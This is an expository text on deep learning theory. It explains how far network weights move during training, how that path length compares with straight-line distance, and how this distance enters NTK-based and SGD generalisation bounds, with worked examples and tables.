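path length = ∫ √(Σ λ r² e^(−2λt)) dt

If two patterns have eigenvalues 4 and 0.25 and each has an initial error of 1, the weights have to move 1/√4 = 0.5 to fit the first pattern, which is learned faster, and 1/√0.25 = 2 to fit the second.

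| Time | Movement in fast direction | Movement in slow direction | Distance from start | Path length so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 1.36 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.96 | 2.03 | 2.24 |
| end of training | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.28 |

The final distance is √(0.5² + 2²) = √4.25 ≈ 2.06. The path length must lie between this and 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, the length if the weights finished moving in one direction before starting in the other. Numerical integration gives 2.28, about 11% longer than the straight line.

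A cruder bound uses only the total size of the error. The weights move at speed ‖Jᵀ(u − y)‖, and the size of the error falls by at least √λ_min for every unit of distance they travel. They therefore travel at most ‖y − f₀‖/√λ_min, which in this example is √2/0.5 ≈ 2.83. Similarly, the error falls by at most √λ_max per unit of distance, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, so the weights travel at least √2/2 ≈ 0.71. If the whole error of size √2 lay in the slow pattern, they would travel exactly 2.83 in a straight line, and if it lay in the fast pattern they would travel 0.71. The distance therefore depends heavily on which patterns the targets contain, and much less on the targets' overall size.

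### When the kernel changes a little

The cruder bound allows the kernel to change, as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive value wherever the weights go. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, used this idea to prove a theorem for non-linear models. Let σ_min and σ_max be lower and upper bounds on the singular values of J, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of K. They assumed that these bounds hold throughout a ball of radius 4‖y − f₀‖/σ_min around the starting weights, and that J varies by at most σ_min²/(2σ_max) within it. This limit is half of σ_min when the two bounds are equal, and a much smaller fraction of σ_min when they are far apart.

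Under these assumptions, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate reaches zero training error along a path of length at most 4‖y − f₀‖/σ_min. No weights within ‖y − f₀‖/σ_max of the initial weights fit the data, so this path is at most 4σ_max/σ_min times as long as the distance to the nearest weights that do. With an even smaller learning rate, the factor of 4 disappears. A version of the theorem for SGD shows that, with high probability, the weights stay within a similar distance of their initial values.

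The paper describes this as a near-shortest path, but how close it is to the shortest depends on the ratio σ_max/σ_min. In the example with two eigenvalues, the ratio is 4, and the guarantee allows a path of length 8.2 when the true length is 2.28. The three leading eigenvalues that Jacot and colleagues measured on MNIST differ by a factor of 59, so the ratio there is at least 7.7. The guarantee weakens with more data, because adding examples never raises σ_min or lowers σ_max, and the initial error grows like √n.

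For a network with one hidden layer and trainable hidden weights, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved a guarantee that holds at any width and from any starting point. It requires the training set to have no more examples than each input has coordinates. MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, far exceeds this limit. The slope of the activation must also stay above a positive constant, which rules out the ReLU. They proved that the path ends at exactly the nearest solution in one non-linear case, a single neuron with a strictly increasing activation and at least as many weights as examples. The argument from perpendicular vectors still works there because the neuron's gradients are always combinations of the training inputs, as in a linear model.

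### How much longer than a straight line?

If the kernel is exactly constant, the loss is a quadratic function of the weights, and the √(log κ) bound of Gupta and colleagues applies. In full, it limits the gradient-flow path to

min(√n, 1 + 2.5√(log κ)) × distance

where κ = λ_max/λ_min is the condition number of K. The √n part comes from the fact that the path never reverses: at worst the weights move along the n edges of a box one after another, and the edges of an n-dimensional box add up to at most √n times its diagonal. For a condition number of one million, the second part gives a factor of about 10.3. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's more general theorem would allow a factor of 1,000.

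No bound of this kind can grow more slowly with κ, because Gupta and colleagues constructed a case in which the path length grows as fast as the bound. In their construction, each eigenvalue is a fixed multiple of the one before. If the multiple is large, the weights move almost all the way along one direction before they start moving along the next, so the path follows the edges of the box.

They also studied losses that are not quadratic. Suppose each step of gradient descent reduces the distance to the nearest minimum by at least a fraction c. The step lengths then shrink geometrically, and for standard step sizes the whole path is at most about 1/c times the initial distance. If each step reduces the remaining distance by 1%, the path is at most about 100 times the initial distance.

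A more flexible condition requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least 2μ times the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. A network with squared loss satisfies this with μ = λ_min for as long as the smallest eigenvalue of its changing kernel stays above λ_min. If the gradient also changes by at most L times the distance moved, the path of gradient flow is at most √(L/μ) times as long as the distance from the starting point to the nearest minimum. For gradient descent, the bound is 2√(L/μ) times that distance. In the worst examples that Gupta and colleagues found, the ratio of path length to distance is at least (L/μ)^(1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, and nobody knows which of the two powers is right.

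Convexity alone gives only a weak bound on path length. For gradient flow in d dimensions, the faster-than-exponential bound mentioned earlier is 2^(2d log d) times the distance. Even in two dimensions, gradient flow on a convex function can circle the minimum infinitely many times, although the path has finite length. Paths are short in the lazy regime because the loss there is quadratic.

### Many small eigenvalues

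The kernel of a real dataset usually has a long tail of small eigenvalues. Seroussi and colleagues modelled this with power laws. Let the k-th eigenvalue be k^(−p) and the squared initial error in the k-th pattern be k^(−q), so that a large q means that the targets consist mostly of the fast patterns. The distance formula becomes

distance² = Σₖ k^(p−q)

and the sum stays finite as the number of patterns grows only if q is greater than 1 + p. With p = 1, which is close to what they measured, the distances are:

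| Decay of squared error | Distance with 100 patterns | Distance with 10,000 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 (same error in every pattern) | 71 | 7,071 |
| q = 1 | 10 | 100 |
| q = 2 (borderline) | 2.28 | 3.13 |
| q = 3 | 1.279 | 1.283 |

When the distance diverges, the target function has no finite RKHS norm, and every additional training example sends the weights further from where they started. The path length diverges too, since it can't be shorter than the distance, but Seroussi and colleagues found that it grows no faster. While there are still slow patterns left to learn, both grow in proportion to t^((1 + (1 − q)/p)/2). For p = q = 1 both grow like √t, and the integrals give a path about 1.2 times as long as the straight line. Neighbouring eigenvalues are close together, so the weights move in many directions at once, which avoids the worst case of Gupta and colleagues. Most of the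 distance also comes from the slowest patterns learned so far, so the earlier bends matter little. The derivation replaces sums with integrals and is partly heuristic.

The "speed limit" of the paper's title connects distance with training time. In gradient flow the squared speed of the weights equals the rate at which the loss falls, and it follows that

T ≥ distance² / (drop in loss)

for training of duration T, whether or not the kernel is constant. Only a straight path at constant speed reaches the limit. Under the power laws, with 0 < q < 1 and q > 1 − p, lazy training comes within a constant factor of it. With q above 1 it falls behind, and the reason is uneven speed, since the path is still nearly straight.

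To test this, Seroussi and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network on up to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared loss, full-batch gradient descent and very small learning rates. The path length stayed within a roughly constant factor of the straight-line distance at every dataset size they tried. The network's kernel was not constant, which suggests that nearly straight paths are not limited to strictly lazy training. However, this was an easy setting, because the networks reached only 30% to 47% test accuracy and there was no SGD noise to lengthen the path.

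### Cross-entropy

Under cross-entropy with ordinary labels, the outputs grow without limit, so there is no end point to calculate. For two classes, let z be the network's output on an example, with its sign chosen so that a positive z is correct. The loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). A linearised network whose kernel has only positive eigenvalues can produce any outputs on the training set, so gradient flow pushes every z towards infinity, even if the labels are random.

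Under cross-entropy, the weights' path has infinite length, but they move along it slowly. For a single example with a kernel value of 1 and a model output z that starts at zero, gradient flow satisfies z + e^z = 1 + t, and the distance the weights have moved equals z. That distance is 4.57 at t = 100, 9.21 at t = 10,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. With squared loss and a target of 1, the same model would stop at a distance of 1. Under cross-entropy, squaring the training time only about doubles the distance, so a very wide network can remain close to its linear approximation for a long time.

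In classification problems, the kernel of a finite-width network cannot stay close to its infinite-width value forever. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) proved this in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* for fully connected and residual ReLU networks of any depth and finite width. Their proof is by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its infinite-width value, its smallest eigenvalue would stay positive, so the outputs would grow without limit. Some weights would then have to grow without limit too, and so would the kernel, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem guarantees only a small departure, λ₀/(2n²) for a limiting kernel with smallest eigenvalue λ₀, but this does not shrink with width. In experiments on six points on a circle and on MNIST digits sorted into odd and even, the kernel appeared to grow indefinitely, but Yu and colleagues did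 not prove that it does. Their theorem is compatible with that of Jacot and colleagues, who fixed the training time before letting the width grow.

The two remedies of Plenk and colleagues, a penalty on distance and softened labels, work by giving the loss a finite minimum. The penalty is ½β‖θ − θ₀‖², added to the cross-entropy. Gradient flow never increases the total, and the penalty starts at zero, so the penalty can never exceed the initial loss L₀. This limits the distance at any width:

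distance ≤ √(2L₀/β)

In the model with one example and β = 0.01, the limit is 11.8, but the weights settle at a distance of 3.36. Plenk and colleagues proved that, for wide enough networks, the speed of the weights also decays exponentially, so their path has finite length. The outputs then differ from the linearised network's by at most a constant times (log m)^c/√m, where c depends only on the architecture. This bound holds at all times and for all inputs in a bounded region. The penalty has to pull the weights towards their initial values, because ordinary weight decay, which pulls them towards zero, takes an infinitely wide network out of the lazy regime and drives its output to zero.

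Softening the labels, for example to target probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, puts the minimum of the loss at a finite output, here log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94. The distance formula for squared loss then applies, with these log-odds in place of the targets y. Target probabilities closer to 1 and 0 require a wider network for the proof to work.

Both results concern the outputs before the softmax, the function that converts them into probabilities. Liu and colleagues had shown that the kernel is not constant if the softmax is part of the network, so Plenk and colleagues treat it as part of the loss. They repeated the odd-or-even MNIST experiment with a four-layer network to compare the two remedies. With ordinary labels, the kernel diverged. With softened labels, it converged, but only after moving substantially from its initial value. With the penalty at β = 0.01, it stayed almost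 constant, even at a fairly small width.

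## Why would a short path mean good generalisation?

These formulas give the distance the weights travel, but a short distance is useful only if it implies low error on new data. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Training ends at weights within some distance R of the starting weights.
2. The functions that the network can compute with weights this close to the start form a small class.
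3. A small class cannot fit random noise well, which means that it has a low Rademacher complexity, of order R/√n for n training examples.
4. When a class has low Rademacher complexity, training error and test error are close for every function in it, including the one that training found.

The generalisation gap (the expected loss on new data minus the training loss) is then at most of order R/√n.

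### Rademacher complexity

The link between a small class and a small gap comes from statistical learning theory and applies to any model. If someone picks a function before looking at the data, its average loss on n examples is a fair estimate of its expected loss. But training picks a function because it does well on those n examples. Suppose the labels of ten examples are coin tosses. A function chosen in advance gets about five right. A class whose functions produce all 1,024 possible patterns of labels always includes one that gets all ten right, but that function will still be wrong half the time on new tosses.

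Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class can fit noise in this way. Give each training input a random sign εᵢ, either +1 or −1, find the function in the class whose outputs match the signs best, and average the result over all possible signs:

complexity = (1/n) × average over signs of [ max over f of Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

A class with a single function has complexity zero, because its matches and mismatches cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of +1s and −1s has complexity 1. A third class has two functions, one that always outputs +1 and one that always outputs −1. On two examples, the two random signs are equal half the time, and one of the functions then scores 2. Otherwise both score 0. The best score averages 1, and dividing by n = 2 gives a complexity of 0.5. On 100 examples, the signs usually split almost evenly, and the complexity falls to about 0.08.

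The standard theorem covers losses that lie between 0 and 1 and change no faster than the output. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every function in the class satisfies

test loss ≤ training loss + 2 × complexity + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

The last term allows for an unlucky draw. It is about 0.04 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

For a linearised network whose weights can move by at most R, the complexity takes only a few lines to work out. The initial outputs are the same for every function in the class, so the random signs cancel them on average. The rest of the sum is the inner product of the weight change with Jᵀε, where ε is the list of signs. It is largest when the weights move a distance R in the direction of Jᵀε, which gives R‖Jᵀε‖. Products of two different signs average to zero, so the average of ‖Jᵀε‖² is the sum of the diagonal entries of K. Therefore

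complexity ≤ (R/n) × √(Σᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ))

If the diagonal entries are of order one, the root is of order √n and the complexity is of order R/√n.

The formula also shows that a distance is short or long only relative to the size of the gradients. If the output starts at zero, multiplying the output by 10 divides the distance by 10 but multiplies every gradient by 10, so the complexity stays the same. Raw distances therefore can't be used to judge which of two models with different output scales generalises better.

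### A bound for wide two-layer networks

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved a bound of this kind for an actual network, not just its linear approximation. The network is the two-layer ReLU network from the opening section, with its output weights fixed. Gradient descent on the squared loss trains the hidden weights, which start as random Gaussian values with standard deviation κ. The inputs have length one, and the targets y lie between −1 and 1. H∞ is this network's infinite-width kernel matrix on the training inputs.

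The theorem has these conditions:

- With high probability, the smallest eigenvalue of H∞ is at least some λ₀ > 0. It is positive whenever no two training inputs are parallel.
- The initial weights are small, with κ at most of order λ₀δ/n, so that the initial outputs are close to zero.
- The width m is at least κ⁻² times a polynomial in n, 1/λ₀ and 1/δ.
- The learning rate is at most of order λ₀/n², and training continues until the network fits the data closely.

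Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ √(2yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y / n) + O(√(log(n/(λ₀δ)) / n))

This bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the output and is zero when the output equals the target. If the labels are +1 and −1, the same expression also limits the share of new examples the network misclassifies. A bound above 1 is vacuous because the loss never exceeds 1.

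The main term follows from the calculation for the linearised network. With initial outputs of zero, the distance formula gives R = √(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y). Every diagonal entry of H∞ is ½, so the complexity is at most R/√(2n), and doubling this gives R√(2/n). With 10,000 examples, a distance of 10 gives a main term of 0.14, and any distance above 71 makes the bound vacuous. The main term does not depend on the width, and anyone can calculate it from the training data without training a network.

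Most of the proof shows that the real network stays close enough to the linearised one. Each neuron in a very wide network moves only a tiny distance, so it can switch between active and inactive on an input only if its weighted sum started within that distance of zero. Few neurons start so close. The others contribute linearly, so the complexity calculation still works, with corrections that vanish as the width grows. The weights also closely follow the path of a linear model, so the total distance they move is only slightly more than √(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y).

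The complexity theorem applies to a class chosen before seeing the data, but R depends on the labels. Arora and colleagues therefore applied it to balls of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to order √(n/λ₀), and used the smallest ball that contains the trained weights. Covering all these cases at once adds only a logarithm to the second term of the bound.

The required width is far too large to be practical. A related theorem in the same paper, on the speed of training, needs a width that grows like n⁷, where n is the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples, n⁷ is 10²⁸, before including the other factors. The networks in the paper's experiments had 10,000 hidden neurons.

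### True labels and random labels

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that large networks can fit randomly labelled images perfectly, although training takes longer than with the correct labels. A complexity measure that ignores the labels cannot explain why only the network trained on the correct labels generalises. The distance the weights move during training depends on the labels, and it can be very different for the two networks.

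Arora and colleagues tested this on two classes of MNIST digits and two classes of CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 training images for each pair. The eigenvalues of H∞ fell off quickly. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. Fitting the true labels therefore takes less time and moves the weights less. As the researchers replaced more of the labels with random ones, in both the training and the test data, the main term of the bound closely tracked the rising test error.

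For completely random labels, the main term has a root-mean-square value of at least 2 on any dataset. The eigenvalues of H∞ add up to n/2, so they average ½, and their inverses average at least 2. With random labels, yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y averages to the sum of these inverses, which is at least 2n, and √(2 × 2n/n) = 2. The bound is then vacuous, as it should be, since no method can predict random labels. By contrast, labels that lie entirely along one dominant eigenvector could bring the main term down to 2/√n, or 0.02 with 10,000 examples.

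If only a share p of the labels is random, the same reasoning gives a root-mean-square value of at least √(4p(2 − p)):

| Share of random labels | Share of labels that are wrong | Main term of the bound, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.28 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.20 |
| 100% | 50% | 2.00 |

The bound thus becomes vacuous once about 13% of the labels are random, however easy the two classes are to tell apart. About half of those random labels are right by chance, so a classifier that ignored the noise would still agree with about 93% of all the labels. The main term follows the trend of the test error well, but its value can be far higher than the error.

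### Functions with a short distance

Some target functions keep yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y below a constant M no matter how many examples there are. For these, a number of examples of order (M + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to bring the test loss down to ε. Arora and colleagues proved that this holds for targets α(β · x)^p, where β is a fixed vector and the power p is 1 or any even number. The distance is then at most 3p|α|‖β‖^p. For β of length one and α = 1, this gives:

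| Target | Limit on the distance | Examples needed for a main term of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| β · x | 3 | 1,800 |
| (β · x)² | 6 | 7,200 |
| (β · x)⁴ | 12 | 28,800 |
| (β · x)¹⁰ | 30 | 180,000 |

The distance for a sum of such functions is at most the sum of their distances, so the result also covers all quadratic functions and smooth functions such as cos(β · x) − 1, whose power series contains only even powers. It does not cover cubes or higher odd powers, because the kernel's power series in xᵢ · xⱼ has no odd powers above the first.

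In high dimensions, the guarantee is weaker than the table suggests. If x is a random vector of length one in 100 dimensions, β · x is typically about 0.1, so (β · x)⁴ is about 0.0001 and a network that always outputs zero would do almost as well. Multiplying the target by about 10,000 brings it up to ordinary size, but also multiplies the limit on the distance by 10,000 and the number of examples by 100 million. In d dimensions, the number of examples the guarantee requires for the target (β · x)^p grows like d^p.

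### Separating signal from noise

Jacot and colleagues pointed out that the slow patterns are often noise. Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, therefore split the patterns into two groups using a cut-off for the singular values of J. The patterns above the cut-off span the "information space", and those below it span the "nuisance space". Training fits the information space quickly, and if most of the label vector lies there, the trained network has a low test error. Fitting the nuisance space is slow and leads to overfitting, so stopping early can help, though it leaves part of the labels unfitted.

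In the earlier example with eigenvalues 4 and 0.25, by time 1 the model has fitted 98% of the fast pattern but only 22% of the slow one, and the weights have moved about a third of their final distance from the start. If the slow pattern is label noise, stopping then avoids fitting most of it.

Oymak and colleagues also give a linear example in which distance affects the test error directly. The model has 500 weights and 200 training examples. The clean inputs lie in a five-dimensional subspace, and both inputs and labels contain added noise. The expected test loss is

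½‖X̄w − ȳ‖² + ½σₓ²‖w‖² + ½σ_y²

where X̄ and ȳ are the clean inputs and labels, w is the list of weights, and σₓ and σ_y set the amount of noise. The middle term arises because the weights multiply the noise in every new input. If training starts from zero, ‖w‖ is the distance travelled, so the test loss contains a penalty proportional to its square. In their simulation, the test loss fell rapidly while the model fitted the five clean directions, and then rose slowly.

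Their theorems for neural networks cover one hidden layer with several outputs, fixed output weights and a smooth activation. Unlike the bound of Arora and colleagues, these theorems can apply to networks of fixed width if the data are structured enough. Some of them also allow any starting weights, including those of a pretrained network. In experiments on deep networks, J had a few large singular values and many small ones. Most of the label vector lay in the information space, while label noise fell in the nuisance space.

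### Limiting the distance without a fixed kernel

If the kernel changes during training, the distance formula no longer applies, but one can still limit the distance by comparing the size of the gradient with the loss. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *From Optimization Dynamics to Generalization Bounds via Łojasiewicz Gradient Inequality*, assume that at every point on the path

‖∇L‖ ≥ c(L − L_min)^θ

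where L is the training loss, L_min is the value it approaches at the end of training, c is positive, and θ is at least ½ and less than 1. With θ = ½, this is the condition that Gupta and colleagues used to limit path length. A larger θ allows the gradient to fade faster as the loss approaches its minimum. L_min does not have to be the lowest loss the network could reach, so the condition also covers training that ends in a local minimum.

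In gradient flow, the weights move at speed ‖∇L‖ and the loss falls at a rate of ‖∇L‖². The weights therefore travel a distance of 1/‖∇L‖ for each unit by which the loss falls, and the condition limits this to 1/(c(L − L_min)^θ). Adding up these distances as the loss falls from L₀ to L_t gives

path length ≤ [(L₀ − L_min)^(1−θ) − (L_t − L_min)^(1−θ)] / (c(1 − θ))

The same limit applies to the distance from initialisation.

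For kernel regression, with the squared loss averaged over the examples, Liu, Yang and colleagues derived θ = ½ and c = √(2λ_min/n), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. With these values, the formula bounds the final distance by ‖y − f₀‖/√λ_min. This is the cruder bound from the previous section, which depends only on the total size of the error and so does not distinguish true labels from random ones.

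They used this to prove that the gap for kernel regression shrinks like 1/√n in two settings. In the first, the number of examples grows in proportion to the input dimension, and the kernels covered include the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network. In the second, the dimension is fixed, the kernel depends only on the distance between inputs, and every pair of training inputs must be at least a minimum distance apart. Large datasets break this last condition, because as more inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, two of them eventually fall closer together than any fixed minimum.

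The bound also applies before training has finished. When the training loss has fallen to a fraction ε of its initial value, the test loss is at most

εL₀ + (a complexity term that grows with the distance so far) + (a term for chance)

At the start of training, the distance is zero and the gap is small, but the loss is still that of an untrained network. As training continues, the loss falls and the complexity term grows. The limit on the distance approaches its final value at a rate that depends on θ. If L_min is zero, then by the time the loss has fallen by 99%, the limit has reached 90% of its final value for θ = ½, but only 63% for θ = 0.785.

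To check the condition on real networks, Liu, Yang and colleagues trained three classifiers with SGD and recorded the loss and the size of its gradient during training. They estimated θ from the slope of the logarithm of the gradient's size against the logarithm of the remaining loss, then chose c small enough for the inequality to hold at every recorded point. The last column below shows the result of the path-length formula for their average values, with the loss starting at log 10 ≈ 2.3, the loss from guessing evenly among ten classes, and ending at zero.

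| Network | Data | θ | c | Limit on path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, 100 hidden neurons | MNIST | 0.785 | 0.066 | 84 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.751 | 0.068 | 73 |
| Wide-ResNet-16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 0.514 | 0.169 | 18 |

The estimates of θ and c stabilised as the researchers included more of the path. The wide network's θ was close to ½, in line with the theory of wide networks. But a finite number of points cannot prove that the inequality holds everywhere. The limits in the last column are for gradient flow, and the noise in SGD would make the paths longer.

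For two-layer networks with both layers trained, the complexity term grows with the square of the distance, because the output multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the other. Liu, Yang and colleagues evaluated this bound on 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cars, using a network with 512 hidden neurons. The bound fell as the number of examples grew. Flipping more labels lowered c and raised θ, and both changes make the bound larger. They presented this as evidence that the bound is not vacuous, but they had left out its constant factors. With the factors in their theorem, the term for chance is about 3√(3m/n) times the largest possible loss, or 1.18 times for this network, so the bound is vacuous here even before adding the complexity term.

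### Path length, distance and the limits of the argument

All these proofs use path length only as an upper limit on distance. The complexity of the ball depends on its radius, not on the route the weights took to their final position, even if that route left the ball. Suppose a network satisfies the conditions of Arora and colleagues on 10,000 examples, and its weights end at a distance of 3 after a winding path of length 100. The main term of the bound is 0.04 if R is the distance and 1.4 if R is the path length. Both are valid upper limits, but the second is useless. A long path can therefore make generalisation harder to prove even when it doesn't make the network generalise any worse.

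The distance also has to grow more slowly than √n. In the power-law model of Seroussi and colleagues, the distance grows at least as fast as √n when too much of the target's error lies in the slow patterns. The ratio R/√n then never shrinks, so the bound gives no reason to expect that more data will help.

A network can move far and still generalise well, because the argument gives only an upper limit. For example, a model with one weight, f(x) = wx, might start at w = 0 and have to learn y = 100x from noiseless examples in which every x is +1 or −1. One example is enough to learn the function exactly, so the test error is zero. But the weight has moved a distance of 100, so 2R/√n falls below 1 only with more than 40,000 examples. The ball contains every function with a slope between −100 and 100, although training on these data would never result in most of them.

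Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels*, consider only functions that training could produce, instead of using the ball. They compare two examples by adding up the inner product of their loss gradients along the training path, which gives a new kernel for each training set. For gradient flow, the loss on any example after training equals its initial loss minus the average of this kernel between that example and the training examples. This equation holds exactly for any network whose output depends smoothly on its weights, even if its features change. The resulting generalisation bound depends on the size of the gradients along the path and on how much the kernel varies between training sets. They report that the bound was 55 times tighter than existing NTK-based bounds in their experiments. Calculating the bound exactly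 would require the paths for every training set that the data distribution could produce.

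## What do the guarantees for SGD say?

The path-length formulas for lazy training assume gradient flow, but the noise in SGD can make the path much longer without moving the weights much further from initialisation.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, outputs w, and is trained on two examples with targets 1 and −1. Under gradient flow from w = 0, the weight does not move, because the two examples' gradients cancel. SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 picks one example at random at each step and moves w a tenth of the way towards its target. The average step has length 0.1, so 1,000 steps make a path of length about 100, yet w always stays between −1 and 1. If both targets are 1, every step goes the same way and the steps shrink, so path length and distance from the start both approach 1.

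The noise fades in the second case because one setting of the weights fits every example. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, derived the general formula. For small batches of M examples, the covariance of a step is approximately

(η²/M) × (average over the training set of gᵢgᵢᵀ)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. Under squared loss, gᵢ is the error on that example times the gradient of the output, so the noise vanishes when all the errors do. Before that, it can dominate. In the image classifiers that Hoffer and colleagues trained, the average step was typically orders of magnitude smaller than the random variation around it, so nearly all of the path length came from noise.

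### One pass over fresh examples

In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, Cao and Gu (2019) proved a guarantee for SGD that doesn't need Rademacher complexity. It covers fully connected ReLU networks of any depth L, with every layer trained, for binary classification with cross-entropy loss and inputs of norm one. SGD makes a single pass over n examples, one per step, and the final network is chosen at random from the n sets of weights along the way.

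Cao and Gu initialise the hidden weights with variance 2/m and multiply the output by √m. The gradients of the output are then of order √m, so the weights need to move only a distance of order 1/√m to change the output by a given amount, compared with a distance of order one under the NTK scaling. Cao and Gu therefore write distances as R/√m, where R corresponds to the distance in the earlier bounds.

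For any R, if the width is at least n⁷ times a polynomial in R and L (and some logarithms), then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ 4 × (average loss of the best linearised network within R/√m) + O(LR/√n + √(log(1/δ)/n))

Each layer of the linearised network may move by at most R/√m. A larger R allows a better fit but increases the second term, LR/√n. With L = 5 layers, n = 10,000 examples and R = 1, this term is 0.05 before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

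The proof uses the fact that a wide network is nearly linear in its weights near their starting values. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the output, so in this region the loss on each example is almost convex in the weights, meaning that it falls below its tangents by at most a small error ε.

Next, pick any comparison weights θ* within R/√m of the start and follow the squared distance from SGD's weights to θ*. A step with gradient gᵢ changes it by −2η gᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*) + η²‖gᵢ‖². Near-convexity guarantees that gᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*) is at least the difference between the two losses on example i, minus ε. Adding up all n steps gives

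Σ lossᵢ(θᵢ) − Σ lossᵢ(θ*) ≤ ‖θ₁ − θ*‖²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ ‖gᵢ‖² + nε

The left-hand side is the regret, the extra loss that SGD incurs compared with using θ* from the beginning. On the right, the initial squared distance is at most LR²/m, and each ‖gᵢ‖² is at most of order Lm. Raising the learning rate η shrinks the first term and increases the second. With η = κR/(m√n), where κ is a small constant, both terms are at most of order LR√n. The regret per example is then at most of order LR/√n, which is the middle term of the theorem.

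The regret adds up losses on training examples, but in a single pass these are also losses on new data. The weights θᵢ depend only on the first i − 1 examples, so SGD in effect tests each network on the next example before training on it. The average result differs from the networks' average test error only by chance. Cao and Gu use a 2004 theorem of Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, which limits how far the average result can fall below the average test error to √(2 log(1/δ)/n), or about 0.024 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. This step, called online-to-batch conversion, explains why the guarantee covers a random network from the path and not the last one. It also explains why the guarantee stops after one pass, since on a second pass the network would already have trained on each example.

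A corollary brings in the labels. It takes R just large enough for a linearised network to fit the data well, which by the distance formula is √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y) times a logarithm. Here Θ is the infinite-width NTK matrix for all the layers, divided by m to suit this scaling. The logarithm arises because cross-entropy never reaches zero, but outputs of order log n bring the loss on every example below 1/√n. Up to logarithms, the test error is then at most of order

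L√(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n)

This bound has the same form as that of Arora and colleagues, who trained only the hidden layer of a two-layer network. Also training the output layer adds a second positive part to the kernel matrix, which can only reduce yᵀΘ⁻¹y. But the constants are unspecified, and the corollary gives no explicit width. The bound also contains a factor of L, a dependence on depth that later theorems improve. Cao and Gu computed √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n), without the factor of L, for a five-layer network on the MNIST digits 3 and 8. It was small for the true labels, rose as they flipped more labels, and could exceed 1 when the labels were completely random.

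### How path length enters the width

The loss is nearly convex only in a small ball around the starting weights, and the proof has to keep all n settings of the weights inside it. Cao and Gu do this by bounding the path length. They show that everywhere in the ball, the gradient of the loss on one example with respect to one layer has length at most of order √m. One step therefore moves a layer by at most about η√m, and n steps by at most about

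n × κR/(m√n) × √m = κ√n × R/√m

SGD can thus travel √n times the comparison radius, up to a constant factor, or 100 times with 10,000 examples. To keep the error ε at order 1/√n, the ball can have a radius of at most about m^(−3/8) n^(−3/8). A ball of this size contains the comparison weights if the width m is of order n³. To contain a path √n times as long, m has to be of order n⁷, which is larger by a factor of n⁴, or 10¹⁶ with 10,000 examples.

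The factor √n is a worst case in which the gradients never shrink. Under cross-entropy they do shrink, since the gradient on an example is at most of order √m times the loss on that example. Suppose some comparison weights fit the data with an average loss of order LR/√n. The regret bound then limits SGD's total loss over the whole pass to order LR√n, and the path in each layer is at most of order

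η√m × LR√n = κLR × R/√m

LR has replaced the √n. This is an improvement whenever LR is smaller than √n, and the guarantee is useful only in that case. By this argument, a width of order n³ would be enough for data that a linearised network can fit. Cao and Gu did not use this argument, and named the width condition as something to improve.

### Swapping one training example

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) takes a different approach, which requires neither wide networks nor a single pass over the data. It compares two training runs that use the same starting weights and the same random choices, on datasets that differ in one example. Training is uniformly stable if the expected losses of the two resulting models differ by at most a small amount s on any test example, for any such pair of datasets. The expected generalisation gap is then at most s, because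 a training example and a new example come from the same distribution and differ only in whether the model trained on them, and swapping one for the other in the training set changes the expected loss by at most s.

For convex losses, the calculation is short. Assume that the gradient on any example has length at most G and changes by at most β times the distance moved. If the learning rates ηₜ are at most 2/β, a step on an example that both datasets share never moves the two copies of the weights further apart. Only a step on the swapped example can, by at most 2ηₜG, and SGD picks that example with probability 1/n. Adding up the steps and converting the distance between the copies into a difference in loss gives

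expected generalisation gap ≤ (2G²/n) × Σ ηₜ

Each step has length at most ηₜG, so the path is no longer than G times the sum of the learning rates. The bound is this maximum length times 2G/n. A schedule that allows a longer path therefore gives a weaker guarantee even if the weights end up near their starting point, whereas the Rademacher argument depended only on their distance from that point. With G = 1 and a constant learning rate of 0.01, every pass over the data adds 0.02 to the bound. After 50 passes the bound reaches 1, which is vacuous for losses between 0 and 1. These numbers don't depend on n, because a pass over more examples takes proportionally more steps.

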